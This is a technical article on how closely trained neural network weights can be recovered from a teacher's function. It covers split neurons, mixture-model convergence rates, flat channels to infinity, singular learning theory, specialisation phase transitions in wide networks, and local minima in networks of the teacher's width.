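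The smaller s is, the larger the weight distance that a given output difference permits. If s is 0.001, an output difference of 0.0001 still permits a weight distance of 0.2. As two neurons become more alike, s falls towards zero, and it reaches zero when they are exact duplicates. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a different class of networks, where knowing that nearly all weights are locally identifiable does not give a minimum value for s.

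### One teacher neuron, two student neurons

An over-parameterised student that matches its teacher has duplicated or cancelling neurons, so s is zero and the bound no longer applies. A short calculation shows which weights are possible in this case when the error is small.

Take a teacher with a single neuron, σ(wx), where σ is smooth. The student has two neurons, each with output weight ½. It would be perfect if both input weights were w, but suppose they are w + δ and w − δ. Expanding each neuron's contribution in powers of δ gives

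½σ((w + δ)x) = ½σ(wx) + ½δx·σ′(wx) + ¼δ²x²·σ″(wx) + …

½σ((w − δ)x) = ½σ(wx) − ½δx·σ′(wx) + ¼δ²x²·σ″(wx) − …

When we add the two lines, the terms linear in δ cancel. The student's output is then σ(wx) plus an error of about ½δ²x²·σ″(wx). The function error ε is therefore proportional to δ², so the weights can be off by order √ε when the function is off by ε.

For a tanh teacher with w = 1, the errors at the input x = 1 are as follows.

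| Weight error δ | Output error, one neuron with weight 1 + δ | Output error, split pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.0032 |
| 0.01 | 0.0042 | 0.000032 |
| 0.001 | 0.00042 | 0.00000032 |

This helps explain why some experiments train to extremely small errors. With constants set to one, an average squared error of 10⁻⁸ means ε = 10⁻⁴, so the weight error can be as large as 0.01. Even at the threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ that Sandbrink and colleagues use, the weight error can be about 0.00003.

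A small function error still means that the average of the two input weights is close to w, because otherwise the terms in δ would not cancel. Someone who knows that the two neurons belong together can average their input weights and recover w far more accurately than from either neuron alone.

ReLU needs a separate calculation because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. If we split ReLU(x) into ½ReLU(x + δ) + ½ReLU(x − δ), the output is wrong only between −δ and δ, and by at most δ/2. The average squared error is proportional to δ³, so a function error of ε allows bias errors of order ε^(2/3), which is smaller than √ε but still much larger than ε.

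### How slowly the weights converge

When the training outputs contain random noise, the function error typically falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. The weight error of a smooth split pair can then fall as slowly as n^(−1/4). At these rates, with constants set to one, 10,000 examples give a function error of 0.01 and a weight error of 0.1. Reducing the weight error to 0.01 takes 100 million examples.

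Statisticians have proved rates of this kind for mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several groups, each with its own distribution. A mixture with too many groups can split one group into two slightly displaced halves, which produces the same cancellation. Chen (1995), in *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Finite Mixture-Models*, derived a rate of n^(−1/2) when the number of groups is known and gave n^(−1/4) as the best possible rate when it is unknown. Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, established both rates for a broad range of mixtures, with n^(−1/4) for those that have too many groups.

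Ho and Nguyen also found cases where the parameter error falls much more slowly. If the components are bell curves with unknown means and variances, splitting one curve makes the blend slightly wider, but narrowing both halves can offset this, so the δ² term cancels too. *Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves their conjecture about how far such cancellation can go. With one extra component, an error of order δ⁴ must remain, and with two, an error of order δ⁶. If the error in the fitted distribution falls as n^(−1/2), the parameter error can then fall as slowly as n^(−1/8) or n^(−1/12), respectively. For 10,000 examples and constants of one, these rates give parameter errors of about 0.32 and 0.46.

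Heinrich and Kahn (2018) corrected Chen's result in *Strong identifiability and optimal minimax rates for finite mixture estimation*. They considered the worst case among all true mixtures near a given one, including those whose groups almost coincide. With one extra component, the best rate that any method can guarantee in this worst case is n^(−1/6), which is slower than n^(−1/4). They also show that for any single fixed mixture, some estimators reach n^(−1/2), so the slow rate partly reflects the method of fitting.

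These rates describe the worst-estimated parameters. *Characterizing Heterogeneous Rates in Finite Mixture Estimation via Partial Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that most individual parameters should converge much faster, particularly those of a group that only one component fits. By the same reasoning, a teacher neuron should be easier to recover if only one student neuron fits it than if several share it.

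The same cancellation occurs in networks, but the theorems do not cover ordinary networks. The closest link is to mixtures of experts, in which a gate divides the work among several smaller models. According to *Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures*, closely related polynomial equations govern the rates for these mixtures. The problem is worse in networks because their output weights can be negative and grow without limit, whereas the shares in a mixture are positive and add up to one.

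### Output weights that run to infinity

Suppose two neurons have input weights w + δ and w − δ, and output weights 1/(2δ) and −1/(2δ). Together they compute

[σ((w + δ)x) − σ((w − δ)x)] / (2δ) ≈ x·σ′(wx)

The left side approximates a derivative, with an error of order δ². At δ = 0.01 the output weights are ±50, and at δ = 0.001 they are ±500, although the function barely changes. As δ approaches 0, the pair becomes a gated linear unit, a linear function multiplied by a gate σ′(wx). If this unit helps fit the data, training can keep reducing the error by moving the input weights closer together and the output weights further apart.

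In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found that networks reached these channels with substantial probability on every dataset, and more often when the target function was rough. They trained 4,420 small networks from random starting weights, mostly with one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons, to fit a polynomial-based test function and random functions of varying roughness. They counted a network as being in a channel if its weight vector was longer than 1,000, two of its neurons had input weights within a cosine distance of 0.001, and more than 90% of each late training update lay in the channel's directions. The networks in channels had training errors similar to those of networks that settled at finite weights.

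Channels are hard to recognise because the slope along them falls as δ³. Even with solvers that followed gradient flow closely, Martinelli and colleagues never saw 1/δ exceed a few hundred. Ordinary optimisers stop much earlier because the error surface becomes steeper across the channel as it becomes flatter along it, and a fixed step size eventually becomes too large. The network then appears to have reached a flat minimum with ordinary finite weights, but their values depend on the step size. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

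In one example, the target is the sum of two S-shaped curves, one shifted left and the other right, and the student has two neurons without biases. The best solution lies at infinity, so no finite weights do as well as the limit. A student with the teacher's exact form always has a perfect finite solution, so channels of this kind are a particular concern when the model's form is wrong. Because of them, two large, opposite output weights don't necessarily reflect two strong connections in the system that produced the data.

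### Stiff and sloppy directions

Exact symmetries, split neurons and channels all create directions in which the weights can move with little effect on the error. Such directions are usually found with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. At a minimum, its eigenvectors give independent directions and its eigenvalues give the curvature in each. Moving a distance r in a direction with eigenvalue h raises the average squared error by about ½hr². If the error is allowed to rise by 0.0001, the weights can move about 0.01 when h is 2, but about 10 when h is 0.000002.

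Researchers call a model sloppy, a term familiar from biological modelling, when its eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. A few stiff combinations of weights then control the outputs, while many sloppy combinations hardly affect them. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) studies sloppiness in linear models, where its connection to the data is easiest to see. In the earlier example with two inputs that differ by about 0.01, the eigenvalues are about 4 and 0.0001 if x₁ has variance one. The data determine w₁ + w₂ well and w₁ − w₂ badly, because the inputs vary very little in the second direction.

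Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, looked for sloppiness in networks trained to approximate a few elementary mathematical functions. They trained single-layer networks and multilayer perceptrons, with and without noise, then examined the eigenvalues and effective rank of each network's Hessian. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions in weight space matter, was consistently low. They also found large groups of networks with indistinguishable functions but different geometry. Because the targets were formulas instead of teacher networks, there were no true weights to measure distance from, so the results concern only how much equally good solutions differ from one another.

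An eigenvalue's size also depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights a network has. For f(x) = a·b·x with true product 6 and inputs of variance one, the non-zero eigenvalue is 26 at (a, b) = (2, 3) but about 7,200 at (0.1, 60). *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that rescaling leaves the rank of such a matrix unchanged but generally changes its eigenvalues. Normalisation therefore matters as much when comparing two networks' curvature as when comparing their weights.

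A zero eigenvalue also does not prove that there is a symmetry. Moving the split pair apart raises the average squared error in proportion to δ⁴, so the second derivative at δ = 0 is zero even though the function changes. Weights can also vary with little effect on the function when there are no exact symmetries. *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reported that networks built to have no structural symmetries can still have large families of nearly equivalent solutions.

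### Counting the directions that matter

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the curvature at one point with the volume of all the weights in a bounded region that have error below a threshold t. As t shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, the error rises quadratically in every direction from that setting. The weights with error below t fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ is d/2.

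The network f(x) = a·b·x has λ = 1/2, although the ordinary formula gives λ = 1 because there are two weights. If the true product is 6, the weights with error below t fill a strip around the hyperbola a·b = 6. The strip's width is proportional to √t and its length hardly changes, so λ is 1/2. When t falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the volume shrinks by a factor of 10 instead of 100, as it would if λ were 1.

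An ordinary direction contributes 1/2 to λ, and a direction of exact symmetry like this one contributes nothing. Moving the split pair apart contributes 1/4, because the condition δ⁴ < t, taken by itself, allows a range of δ proportional to t^(1/4).

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every set of weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. A network's error, K, is how much lower its average log-probability for the data is than the true function's. With Gaussian noise, K is proportional to the average squared difference between the network's output and the true function's. After n examples, the probability of weights with error K has been multiplied by about e^(−nK) relative to that of the best weights, so only weights with K below about 1/n remain plausible.

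Their share of the original volume is about n^(−λ). The model's probability for the whole dataset is therefore smaller than the true function's by about this factor, which adds a total of λ·log n to its log loss. (The same quantity is a description length, which links λ to compression.) The extra loss on the next example is the increase in that total:

λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n ≈ λ/n

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. For the earlier linear network with 1,100 weights, whose function depends on only 10 numbers, λ is 5 if the teacher's function is not zero. It would be 550 if every weight mattered independently. After 10,000 examples, the expected extra loss is therefore about 0.0005, rather than the 0.055 that λ = 550 would give. A Bayesian learner can predict well while remaining almost completely uncertain about most combinations of weights.

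The formula describes an average over many plausible sets of weights as n becomes large, whereas gradient descent normally produces a single set. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum, so applying it to real networks requires generalising it. The LessWrong discussion of *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* also raises doubt about whether the large-n formula holds for finite amounts of data.

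### What the freedom in the weights makes possible

The loose connection between functions and weights also has a benefit. In *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the best-fitting network with at least one hidden layer predicts an outcome Y from inputs X better than a constant does whenever the average of Y depends on X. For some such relationship, a smooth model does no better than a constant if it meets two identifiability conditions at a constant function. The first is that every small change of parameters alters the function to first order. The second, which is inverse stability at a single point, is that functions close to the constant have parameters close to the constant's.

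A comparison with logistic regression illustrates the difference. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve S(α + βx) to the probability of an event. Suppose the event is slightly more likely when x is far from zero in either direction. The logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so its best fit is a flat line. A network with one hidden neuron computes γ + κ·S(α + βx), where κ is an output weight. It can place a small step at large positive x and predict slightly better than the flat line.

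The extra parameters γ and κ also make the network non-identifiable, because α and β have no effect when κ is zero. With a small κ, the network can stay close to a constant while its hidden neuron takes any shape that α and β allow. An identifiable model near the constant can change its function in only as many independent ways as it has parameters. If a weak relationship is uncorrelated with all of these changes, small parameter changes do not help the model fit it, and large ones move the function too far from the constant.

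Chatterjee and Sudijono suggest that non-identifiability is what distinguishes networks from other smooth parametric models. Their theorem concerns the best possible network given unlimited data, and gradient descent may not find that network.

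## How much data the weights need compared with the function

The n^(−1/4) rate applies to students with more neurons than the teacher. Even a student with the teacher's own architecture can predict well with far fewer examples than it needs to bring its weights close to the teacher's. With too few examples, its individual neurons may not resemble the teacher's at all.

Theorists rule out poor training as the cause by studying a student that makes the best possible use of the data. This student is given the teacher's architecture, the noise level and the probability distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. It uses the examples to compute the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, and predicts the average output over that distribution. No other method has a smaller expected squared error. If even this student cannot match the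 teacher's neurons, the examples do not contain enough information to do so.

### Two neurons with one estimate

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, analysed a network with two hidden neurons that vote on the output:

output = sign(sign(w₁·x) + sign(w₂·x))

The output is 1 or −1 when the neurons agree and 0 when they disagree. The inputs and the teacher's weights are normally distributed random numbers, and the number of inputs, d, is large.

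Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the function, so an average over the posterior always gives them the same weights. The theory removes this ambiguity by giving the student an arbitrarily small hint about which neuron is which. Below about 2.04 examples per input dimension, the hint makes no difference, and the best estimates of w₁ and w₂ are identical. Each aligns equally with both teacher neurons, so the student in effect has only one neuron. Above 2.04, each estimate aligns with a different teacher neuron, which is called specialisation. With 10,000 inputs, the size that Aubin and colleagues simulated, specialisation begins at about 20,400 examples, or roughly one for each of the 20,000 weights.

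Physicists call such a change a phase transition, because in large networks it happens at a sharply defined amount of data. With two voting neurons, the alignment grows smoothly from zero. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports that it also does so in a network that sums the outputs of its ReLU neurons without a final vote. Just past the threshold, the alignment grows as the square root of the amount of extra data.

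If the number of voting neurons K in a committee is large but much smaller than d, the error first levels off at about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the formula that Aubin and colleagues use, this is the error of a student that knows the exact sum of the teacher's input weight vectors but nothing about any single neuron. At about 7.65 examples per weight, the neurons specialise together and the error drops suddenly.

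### What a wide network learns first

In many practical networks, the hidden layer is about as wide as the input. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) therefore let the hidden width k grow in proportion to the input dimension d. The number of input weights, k·d, is then proportional to d², so they measure the number of examples n by the ratio α = n/d². With d = 150 and k = 75, there are 11,250 input weights, and α = 1 means 22,500 examples, or two per weight.

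Such a student learns very little from much smaller datasets. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) concludes that when n is only proportional to d, no method does better than kernel methods, which fit a linear model to features fixed in advance. Networks gain an advantage when n is of order d².

What the student learns at this point depends on how the activation function splits into simpler parts. For normally distributed inputs, a neuron's total z is also normally distributed. Hermite polynomials are a sequence of polynomials, beginning with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, that are uncorrelated with one another under this distribution. Any common activation function is a weighted sum of them and a constant:

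σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + (μ₂/2)(z² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

The teacher's function is the sum of its neurons, so it splits in the same way. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the neurons' input weights wⱼ, and V the diagonal matrix of their output weights aⱼ.

| Part of the function | Depends on the weights through | Distinct entries when d = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, a vector | 150 |
| Quadratic | Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ = WᵀVW, a matrix | 11,325 |
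| Cubic | The corresponding three-way array | 573,800 |

With on the order of d² examples, the student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and the quadratic part with useful accuracy. The cubic array has far too many entries to estimate separately, so the student can learn it only by finding the 11,250 weights that generate it. Until the student finds them, the cubic and higher parts act like extra noise in the teacher's outputs.

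Barbier and colleagues call this stage the universal phase because the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's input weights, as long as those weights have mean zero and variance one. Teachers with weights of 1 and −1 give the same error as teachers with normally distributed weights. In this phase, the trained network's neurons agree with the teacher's no more than chance, even after the best possible matching, but its matrix WᵀVW matches the teacher's more closely as the data accumulate.

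Predictions can be very good in this phase. For a ReLU teacher with equal output weights and k = d/2, the Hermite coefficients imply that the linear and quadratic parts account for about 97% of the variance in the output. A student could therefore match nearly all of the teacher's behaviour without identifying any of its neurons. For tanh(2z), the other activation function that Barbier and colleagues tested, the quadratic part is zero because the function is odd. The linear part accounts for about 84% of the variance, and the student cannot capture the remaining 16% until it specialises.

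### A function that can be learned exactly while the weights cannot

If the activation function is σ(z) = z², there is no cubic part, and the student never has a reason to specialise. Suppose all output weights are 1, and a teacher with two inputs and two neurons has input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). It computes x₁² + x₂². If we turn both weight vectors by 45°, the student computes

[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² + [(x₁ − x₂)/√2]² = x₁² + x₂²

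Any other angle gives the same result. In larger networks the function is xᵀWᵀWx. Replacing W by OW, where O is any rotation that mixes the k neurons, leaves WᵀW, and therefore the function, unchanged. This continuous symmetry is much larger than the permutations and sign flips of a tanh network.

With d = 150 and k = 75, we can count how much of W the function determines.

| | Calculation | Number |
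|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 75 × 150 | 11,250 |
| Independent rotations that change nothing | 75 × 74 / 2 | 2,775 |
| Numbers that fix the function | 11,250 − 2,775 | 8,475 |

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived how much data the ideal student needs to learn this function perfectly from noise-free outputs. For large networks with κ = k/d no greater than 1, the threshold is

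α = κ − κ²/2

At κ = 0.5 this gives α = 0.375, or about 8,438 examples when d = 150, which is almost exactly one example for each of the 8,475 numbers. The difference is k/2, which the formula leaves out because it becomes negligible as d grows. Once k reaches d, the threshold stays at α = 1/2 however many neurons the teacher has, because WᵀW has at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries.

Past the threshold, the student predicts every output correctly but has not recovered W. A normal distribution of weights is the same in every direction, so every rotated version of W remains as probable as the true one. When k = 75, a randomly rotated student neuron typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with any given teacher neuron, and more examples cannot improve this similarity. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) stress in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width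 shallow neural networks near interpolation* that the threshold of Maillard and colleagues marks the recovery of WᵀVW and so differs from specialisation.

Knowledge from outside the data can break the symmetry. If the student knows that every teacher weight is 1 or −1, it can reject almost every rotation, because rotating W generally produces other values. This leaves only reorderings and sign flips of the neurons. Barbier and colleagues predict that specialisation then occurs, even with a quadratic activation function. Identifying the weights here requires the assumption about their values as well as the data, because the data alone would leave the rotation undetermined.

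In the quadratic case, Maillard and colleagues give an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches the ideal student's error in polynomial time for large networks, so training is not the difficulty. The algorithm estimates WᵀW directly and uses the known statistics of its eigenvalues to remove noise from the estimate. They also trained students by gradient descent from random starting weights. With noise-free data, these students fitted the examples perfectly but had about twice the optimal error on new inputs. Averaging the outputs of students with different starting weights brought the error close to the optimum. This is what we would expect if each run picked more or less at random from the weights that fit the data.

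### Why other activation functions allow specialisation

A cubic part would make the rotated student's output differ from the teacher's. If the two neurons in the small example cubed their totals instead of squaring them, the teacher would output 1 at (1, 0) and the student rotated by 45° would output 0.71.

In a wide network, the agreement between two neurons on the quadratic part of the function depends on the square of their cosine similarity, their agreement on the cubic part depends on its cube, and so on. Suppose a student neuron has a similarity of 0.1 with each of 75 teacher neurons. The squares add up to 0.75, but the cubes add up to only 0.075 and the fourth powers to 0.0075. A perfect match with one teacher neuron gives 1 for every power. Many weak similarities are therefore enough to learn the quadratic part, but learning the higher-order parts requires actual matches.

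Once α passes a threshold, the gain from fitting these higher parts is large enough for the ideal student to align a substantial fraction of its neurons with the teacher's. If all output weights are equal, nearly all the neurons specialise together. Otherwise, the neurons with the largest output weights specialise first, because their larger effect on the outputs is easier to distinguish from the noise.

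Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, followed this sequence in a tanh network with 200 inputs, 100 neurons and output weights of about ±1.34 and ±0.45, in equal numbers. A neuron with a large output weight contributes nine times as much variance as one with a small output weight. The neurons with large output weights specialised first, and the others followed only at about α = 5, which is 200,000 examples, or ten for every input weight. This second step reduced the error only slightly, so someone watching the error alone could easily miss that half of the neurons had been unidentified until then. With a continuous range of output weights, the theory predicts infinitely many such transitions.

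Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a condition for each neuron when the activation function has no quadratic part. The student can recover neuron i when

(n/d) · aᵢ² / (noise variance + current error)

exceeds a constant that depends on the activation function. Here the squares of all the output weights add up to 1, and the current error is the ideal student's squared error on noise-free outputs. The unlearned neurons are part of the noise, so each recovery makes the next one a little easier. As the data grow, the similarity of each neuron jumps from zero to a substantial value when it meets the condition.

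Suppose the teacher's output weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Four times as many examples then let the student recover about twice as many neurons and halve its error. To recover all k neurons, it needs on the order of k²d examples. For k = 100 neurons and d = 200 inputs, with constants set to one, that is 2 million examples for 20,000 input weights. The student's predictions improve throughout, even while most of the teacher's neurons are still unknown.

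### How well the formulas hold up

Most of these thresholds and error curves come from the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The method analyses several copies of the student, all given the same examples, and then takes the limit as the number of copies goes to zero. This limit has no general mathematical justification, but Aubin and colleagues proved the resulting formula for networks with a small fixed number of neurons, under one technical assumption.

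For wide networks there is no such proof, and the calculation needs further approximations. Barbier and colleagues assume that the outputs of the copies on a new input are jointly normally distributed, and they replace the true distribution of WᵀVW with a simpler one that has a matching average. They do not expect the formulas to be exact. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* they conjecture that the formulas are exact for activation functions without a quadratic part, such as tanh, and leave the question open for others, such as ReLU. For a purely quadratic network with normally distributed weights and k smaller than d, solving the equations seems to give some specialisation, which a rigorous result rules out. Numerical error could be the reason, because the quantity used to choose between the two solutions differs by no more than about 1%.

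Nguyen and Barbier derived their condition for individual neurons with a leave-one-out argument, which reduces the problem to one neuron at a time, rather than with the replica method. Like the replica method, this argument is not a proof, and they checked its predictions against simulations.

The simulations agree closely with the formulas. Barbier and colleagues used d = 150 and k = 75, with ReLU and tanh(2z), several distributions of output weights and a noise variance of 0.1. They averaged each result over ten teachers and training sets. They sampled weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which visits each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. When these runs started at the teacher's weights, their errors followed the predicted curve for a specialised student. The ReLU error fell gradually in the universal phase, while the tanh error stayed flat until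 the threshold and then dropped, as expected from its missing quadratic part.

Starting the runs at the teacher's weights is a reasonable way to check the predicted error, but it skips the problem of finding the specialised solution. The runs therefore support the claim that the data are sufficient, but give no evidence that ordinary training would find that solution.

The main simulations also use unstructured random inputs. Barbier and colleagues repeated the tanh experiment with MNIST digits shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random teacher. The errors again matched the prediction, except when there were few examples. The researchers suggest that this exception may arise because the digits vary unusually strongly in a few directions.

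### Deeper networks

With two hidden layers, the student can recover one layer without recovering the other. Barbier and colleagues studied tanh networks with 200 inputs and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. When the output weights were normally distributed, the first layer specialised first. The second began to specialise at about α = 2.8, or 112,000 examples for 30,000 hidden weights. Under the equations, the second layer can align with the teacher's only if the first has already begun to. A good match in the first layer of such a network is therefore weak evidence about the second.

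The student can also partly learn the product of the two weight matrices, W₂W₁, before it learns either factor. Like WᵀVW in the network with one hidden layer, this product is a combination of weights that helps prediction without identifying the neurons.

The order in which the layers specialise varies between models. With equal output weights, the second layer and the product jump together. For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues treat only activation functions with no linear or quadratic part, and in that case all the layers specialise at the same α. Nguyen and Barbier look at larger changes in the amount of data and find that the first layer and the strongest neurons of the second layer appear in a single jump.

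### When the data suffice but training fails

An ideal student may need an impossibly long computation to find the specialised solution. Aubin and colleagues compared the ideal student with approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly passes estimates between the examples and the weights. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm does better on these problems, but nobody has proved it. For two voting neurons with weights of 1 and −1, about 1.54 examples per input dimension are enough in principle for perfect prediction, but the algorithm needs about 1.99. The gap is much wider when the number of neurons, K, is large. In principle, it is enough for the number of examples per input dimension to grow in proportion to K, but the algorithm stays at the error of 0.28 unless that number is at least of order K².

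Wide networks have a similar obstacle. In the ReLU simulations with d = 150 and equal output weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs from random starting weights stayed at the error of the universal phase, even where the specialised solution was better. For tanh, runs from random starts did reach the specialised solution at this size. But when Barbier and colleagues increased d in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, runs with either activation function quickly reached the universal error and then stalled there. The time they took to leave this plateau grew exponentially with d, so a delay that is tolerable at d = 150 soon becomes prohibitive in larger networks.

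Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, behaved similarly. With equal teacher output weights, α = 5 and almost no noise, its error fell quickly, stalled, and began to fall again only after a number of steps that grew exponentially with d. With ReLU, the error plateaued at twice the universal error. A single random draw from the posterior has twice the error of the posterior average, so Adam seems to have found roughly one such draw. Extra student neurons lowered this plateau but did not produce specialisation. For teachers whose input weights were each either 1 or −1, a simpler sampling method found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher.

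The evidence for an obstacle is strongest when the output weights are equal or take a few distinct values. For a continuous distribution, such as normally distributed output weights, the question is unsettled. Barbier and colleagues saw no clear sign of exponential times in that case, but they consider their tests inconclusive and call for larger ones. Nguyen and Barbier got an encouraging result when they used Adam to train students on a teacher whose output weights fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Students narrower than the teacher, with about as many neurons as the data could identify, came close to the ideal error.

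The exponential times also assume a fixed dataset of order d² examples. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies gradient descent with a new example at every step and all output weights equal. When the activation function has linear and quadratic parts, the network goes through the same stages during training as the ideal student does with growing data. It learns the linear part first and then the quadratic part, at which point it has found W only up to a rotation. Specialisation comes later, after a number of examples that grows roughly as kʳ, where r is the degree of the first non-zero Hermite term beyond the quadratic. This degree is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero.

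This is polynomial, so ordinary training can find the teacher's neurons if it has enough examples. But the number of examples needed grows faster than the network. If k and d both become ten times larger, the number of weights grows 100-fold, while the estimated number of examples grows about 1,000-fold for tanh and 10,000-fold for ReLU, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with a fixed step size and up to 560 neurons, Zhou and colleagues found that specialisation came sooner than estimated, at a rate that would mean the number of examples grows roughly 300-fold for r = 3 and 1,000-fold for r = 4.

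## How network width and starting weights decide which solution is found

Even when the data determine the teacher's weights, training can end at different weights, depending on the student's width and starting weights. Extra neurons make a low function error easier to reach, but they also enlarge the set of weights that reach it, so a wide student's weights are harder to interpret.

### Where students of the teacher's size get stuck

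A student with the same width as the teacher can match it exactly, but training often misses that solution. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the error, so it can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) mapped these minima for ReLU networks without biases and with all output weights fixed at 1. Their teacher had 17 neurons whose weight vectors were at right angles to one another. They averaged the error over all normally distributed inputs, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

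The minima form families that differ in how many student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match. The remaining neurons change their directions and lengths to offset the resulting error. The gradient is then zero, so the misdirected neurons stay where they are. The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for students of three widths, leaving out runs that ended outside the five classes listed.

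| Misdirected neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect solution) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one neuron to the student eliminates the family of minima in which a single neuron points in the wrong direction. An 18-neuron student can reproduce any minimum of the 17-neuron student by setting its last neuron's weights to zero. Safran and colleagues proved in 2021 that the extra neuron can create a direction that lowers the loss from such a point. Huang and colleagues tested this by slightly disturbing the weights and training for another 1,000 steps. The 17-neuron student stayed at its minimum, while the wider students moved away.

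With the extra neuron, the student still has some minima with two or more misdirected neurons, in arrangements that the narrower student cannot form. The size of the extra neuron's benefit is also uncertain. A second set of runs in the same paper reached the perfect solution from 64% of starts with 18 neurons and 78% with 19.

### Why similar teacher neurons are hard to recover

The chance of success also depends on the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues trained students as wide as the teacher on three kinds of teacher. Maximally dissimilar teachers have input weights that point in directions as different as possible, with half of the output weights +1 and half −1. Standard teachers have random, normally distributed input weights and no biases. Minimally dissimilar teachers have input weights that all lie within 22.5° of a common direction and output weights that are all +1, so their neurons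 differ mainly in their biases.

Each student learned from 10,000 normally distributed inputs. The errors of converged runs fell into two widely separated groups, so the success threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ distinguishes perfect solutions from local minima. These are the success rates for ReLU networks with two inputs.

| Teacher neurons | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
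| 2 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 48.3% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 50.5% | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 3.0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |

Each entry in the first three rows is based on 1,500 runs. With 16 neurons, only about 300 of the 1,500 runs finished, so the last row is much less reliable. Other activation functions gave a similar ranking. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, none of the 1,500 students recovered a minimally dissimilar teacher with eight neurons.

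More inputs generally helped. For minimally dissimilar ReLU teachers with four neurons, the success rate rose from 31% with two inputs to 63% with eight, then fell to 48% with sixteen.

Teacher neurons that point in similar directions are hard to recover partly because a randomly initialized student's neurons point in many different directions, so most of them start far from all the teacher neurons. For two teacher neurons separated by an angle θ, Sandbrink and colleagues calculate that the expected similarity to the best-matched student neurons is proportional to sin(θ/2), which is about one-fifth as large at 22.5° as at 180°.

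A ReLU neuron that starts far from its target can drift until its kink lies outside the range of the training inputs. The neuron is then either off for every input or on for every input. A neuron that is always off has no gradient and cannot recover, while one that is always on acts as a linear function and may also be stuck. In tests with one teacher neuron and one student neuron, every student whose output weight started with the wrong sign failed.

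The teacher neurons' directions and output signs both affect success. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave dissimilar teachers equal output signs, or similar teachers mixed signs, success was only slightly higher than for minimally dissimilar teachers. Equal signs pushed the kinks of more student neurons outside the data, while mixed signs produced more local minima with every kink still inside it. In a two-neuron version, both student neurons settled on the same teacher neuron and left the other unmatched.

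Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher. This gives an output weight time to change sign before the neuron's kink moves outside the range of the data. Switching from gradient flow to Adam did not help.

### Why wider networks are easier to train

Extra neurons also change the shape of the error surface around perfect solutions. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) study the condition number of this surface, the largest curvature divided by the smallest non-zero curvature. Gradient descent needs steps short enough for the most sharply curved direction, so a large condition number makes progress slow in the flatter ones.

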